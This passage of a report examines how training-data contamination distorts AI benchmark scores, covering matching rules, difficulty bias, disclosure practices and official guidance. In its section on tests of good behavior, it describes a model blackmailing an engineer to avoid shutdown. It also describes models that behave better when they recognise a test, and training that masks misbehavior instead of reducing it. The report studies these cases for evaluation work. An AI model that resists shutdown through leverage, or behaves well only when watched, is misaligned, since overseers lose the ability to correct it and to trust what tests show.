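Here, s is the score on the whole benchmark, f is the share of items the rule flags, and a is the score on the flagged items. For the paraphrase rule, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.30 × 0.90) / 0.70 = 0.757. For the computation rule, f is 1, so the formula would divide by zero.

A rule that flags only 5% of the items can't change the score much, so the 79.2% is less reassuring than it looks. Even if the model had answered all 50 flagged items correctly, the clean subset's score would still be 78.9%. With 300 flagged items, it could have fallen as low as 71.4%. When a developer reports that removing string matches barely changed the score, the reason may be only that the filter found few matches.

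A broader rule also leaves fewer items to score, which makes the score less precise. With 700 items in the clean subset, the 75.7% score has a margin of error from chance alone of about 3 points either way. If the computation rule had left 20 items, a score of 80% on them would have a margin of about 18 points, too wide to be of much use.

When the computation rule flags every item, the developer can't use this benchmark to tell whether a model with this training data worked out any methods. The developer can still cite the 75.7% to claim that the model solves new questions of this kind. Evidence for the third claim would have to come from other problems, ideally ones that nobody had solved when the training data was collected.

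### When easy items have more duplicates

The clean subset's score can fall even if exposure had no effect on the model. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data, so removing the flagged problems leaves a harder test.

This could explain the whole drop under the paraphrase rule. Suppose half of the 1,000 items are easy and half are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right, whether or not it has seen them.

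| | Easy items | Hard items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 500 | 500 | 80% |
| Flagged items | 250 | 50 | 90% |
| Clean subset | 250 | 450 | 75.7% |

These are the same scores as in the earlier table, but here the model gained nothing from the matches. An auditor who saw only the totals might conclude that contamination had inflated the score by 4.3 points.

Comparing flagged and unflagged items of the same difficulty solves this problem. In this example, the model scores 95% on both groups of easy items and 65% on both groups of hard ones, so there is no sign that exposure helped. When easy and hard items are again weighted equally, the clean score returns to 80%. If the model had scored 95% on flagged easy items and 85% on unflagged ones, exposure would be a more plausible explanation.

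This correction needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model under test. CodeForces problems have difficulty ratings, but many benchmarks have no such ratings. For those, an auditor can use the scores of a model that didn't train on the matching texts, as the phi-1 study did with StarCoder.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same bias with exact copies. Specialists write hard items in controlled settings, so these items circulate less widely than easy ones. The paper argues that contamination therefore leaves most of a benchmark's useful information in its hardest items.

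The bias can also be in the opposite direction. About half of the ZebraLogic puzzles leaked into Olmo 3's training data, but the share was at least 70% for grids of 4 × 4 or larger. Larger puzzles are generally harder, so removing the leaked ones would leave an easier test and could hide a real advantage from the leak. Training on some items can also raise scores on the rest, as it did with the murder mysteries in MuSR. The clean subset's score may therefore be higher or lower than the score the model would have had without exposure.

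### Tests of dangerous abilities

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Some of these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. If the model has seen the test items, its score may overstate the danger, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. This wastes time and money but errs on the side of caution.

A developer is no longer being cautious if it uses contamination to explain away a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about making a toxin, and the audit finds the relevant methods in its training data. A remembered method is as dangerous as one the model worked out, because either could help someone make the toxin. The developer should discount only the answers that the model gives on the test but can't give when someone asks in their own words.

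Remembered solutions matter less if the threat is an attack on a system that nobody has attacked before, because repeating published solutions to old security exercises is weak evidence that a model could carry out such an attack. So the developer should state which threat the test is meant to measure before discounting any items.

### Tests of good behavior

Contamination in tests of good behavior is dangerous because it can make a model seem better behaved than it is. The model may have learned how to act in the test without learning to act that way elsewhere.

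*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic tests in which a model has a strong goal and a chance to achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to them. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

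| Extra training | Misbehavior across three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also explain the model's values | About 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users, with about a 28th as much data as the row above | About 1% |

The last two versions look equally safe on these tests, but the version trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenarios like those in the tests makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

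Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on those scenarios. This comparison is less direct than the experiment because the models also differ in other ways.

A string filter would have missed this problem. The generated scenarios resembled the tests in structure, so only a rule that detects shared structure would find them. The advice data would pass even that rule, because in it the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. For a claim that a model behaves well in general, audits in very different situations serve as a control benchmark.

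For behavior tests, it may also matter whether the model has read about the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a test, and its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may notice without mentioning it. An article describing a blackmail test could help a model recognize one, even if the article contains none of the test's text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Other auditors should search the data for descriptions of a test as well as copies of it.

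### Does a useful model need new problems?

A developer could object that people mostly ask for routine programs, letters and summaries, so a model that only adapts familiar solutions is still useful. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that covering such tasks in training is a legitimate goal.

The strength of the objection depends on how many of a user's tasks are unfamiliar. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. An office where one task in ten is unfamiliar would see an overall success rate of 85%. That is close to the 90% a benchmark of familiar tasks would predict, so the office can mostly ignore the distinction. A research laboratory where eight tasks in ten are unfamiliar can't ignore it, because its success rate would be only 50%.

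The objection also doesn't excuse leaked test items. Training on many kinds of bookkeeping problems may help an accountant who uses the model, but memorizing the answers to 1,000 particular test questions won't, because the accountant will ask different questions. So even a developer who claims only that a model is useful for common tasks needs to look for copies and paraphrases of test items.

Novelty also matters for forecasts, because people use rising scores to predict what later models will do. Suppose a score rises from 60% to 80% because the training data has come to cover more of the problem types in the benchmark. If developers keep adding examples, scores will probably keep rising on tasks that have examples. But the trend is weak evidence of how models will do on tasks that nobody has examples of, such as finding the cause of a new disease.

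Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that growing numbers of duplicates explain part of the improvement on reasoning benchmarks. They didn't measure this over time, and they searched only Olmo 3's training data. They also warn against reading their work as debunking what models can do. They think the gains are real, but that duplicates make it harder to tell how general those gains are.

A developer who aims only to cover common tasks could report that a model scores 80% on common programming tasks and that similar tasks were in its training data. This is useful to most customers, and it doesn't imply that the model would do as well on unfamiliar work.

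### What developers disclose

Developers have often published too little for readers to judge even the weakest claim. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined 30 models and found information about overlap for nine. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five published statistics and described their methods. The researchers got information about three more models by contacting the developers. The researchers argue that anyone who reports a score on a public test should also publish overlap statistics, the training data or both.

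Angulo and colleagues looked more recently at 41 documents, about half from AI organizations and half research papers on evaluation. They sort contamination into five types, according to what reaches the model:

- the test item, in any form
- the material that its author used to write it
- the outcome of an event that the item asks the model to predict
- the general pattern of the items
- an answer that the model finds during the test

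None of the 41 documents addressed all five. The study's other counts are less certain, because two outside coders often disagreed about how to classify a document. Their median agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about whether a question applied to a document, which suggests that a disclosure form also needs clear instructions on when to fill in each field.

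### Four ways to improve a report

The main proposals for better reports add different information, and none of them is enough alone.

| Proposal | What readers learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| State the matching rule | Which claims the audit can support | How much exposure changed the score |
| Give scores under several rules | How much the result depends on the rule | Whether the flagged items were easier, and whether exposure also helped on the others |
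| Add a control benchmark | Whether the ability extends to a related test | Whether the control has leaked too |
| Use fresh items | How the model does on questions that weren't in its training data | Whether it had practiced the same templates or methods |

Stating the matching rule takes almost no effort. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends also recording what access the auditors had, how they calibrated their method, how they checked for false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the training data cutoff. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with a field for contamination controls that accepts "unknown", so an outsider can report a score without implying that the training data was clean.

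Reporting scores under several rules takes more work, but it prevents a developer from choosing whichever rule gives the best result. For the 1,000-item benchmark, a developer might write: "The model scored 80% overall and 75.7% on the 700 items without a paraphrase in the training data. After we adjusted for difficulty, the second score was 80%. A search for shared methods flagged every item, so we make no claim about new methods."

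If the developer also publishes which items each rule flagged and which items the model got right, readers can check these figures or apply their own rule. Item numbers are enough for this, so the test questions can stay private.

For familiar patterns, Angulo and colleagues suggest a test that needs no training data. Before scoring the model, the developer chooses changes to the test items that shouldn't affect the ability being tested, such as new names or numbers. The developer then reports the scores on the original and changed items, with margins of error. Fixing the changes in advance stops the developer from trying several kinds and reporting only the one with the smallest drop.

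Spiesberger and colleagues want developers to report how many duplicates their filters find, in addition to a control benchmark from the same field. This could make careful developers look worse, because a developer who searches with a broad rule will find more matches than one who barely looks. The researchers warn readers not to assume that Olmo 3's data is unusually contaminated just because its developers let others search it. Match counts are comparable only if auditors used the same rule and searched the data equally thoroughly.

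Fresh items are the most direct remedy for copies and paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues favor continually updated benchmarks and ones that draw questions at random from a growing pool. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that benchmark authors hold some items back from the start and check whether their source material is common in training data. New questions built from the same templates as the old ones support only the second claim, and only if the model hasn't trained on those templates.

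### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, draft guidelines for choosing automated benchmark tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidelines as preliminary and voluntary. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft includes guidance on qualifying claims and suggests publishing results for individual items. The researchers support both, and add that one run doesn't show that a model is reliable.

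The international network's guidance followed in July 2026. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim from the results. It warns that training on a benchmark's contents or format can raise scores, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. But it gives no rule for deciding when a training text counts as the benchmark's contents, so an evaluator could follow the advice and still have no basis for choosing between 79.2% and 75.7%.

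NAAIMES notes that the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for evidence that model evaluations are valid, reproducible and informative about real-world conditions. A score that comes from memorized test items would probably not meet that standard.

NIST is also drafting a standard for public documents about AI models. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has fields for the training datasets, the evaluation datasets and the results. Its model template has no field for overlap between the training and evaluation datasets, though a developer could mention overlap in the optional "training data limitations" field. Adding a field for the matching rule and the share of items it flagged would fill this gap.

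NIST has also started testing models itself, on data that developers can't see. The program begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden data is a strong defense against copied test items, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents only the first of their five types of contamination. A model may still have been trained on the published material that the hidden questions were based on.
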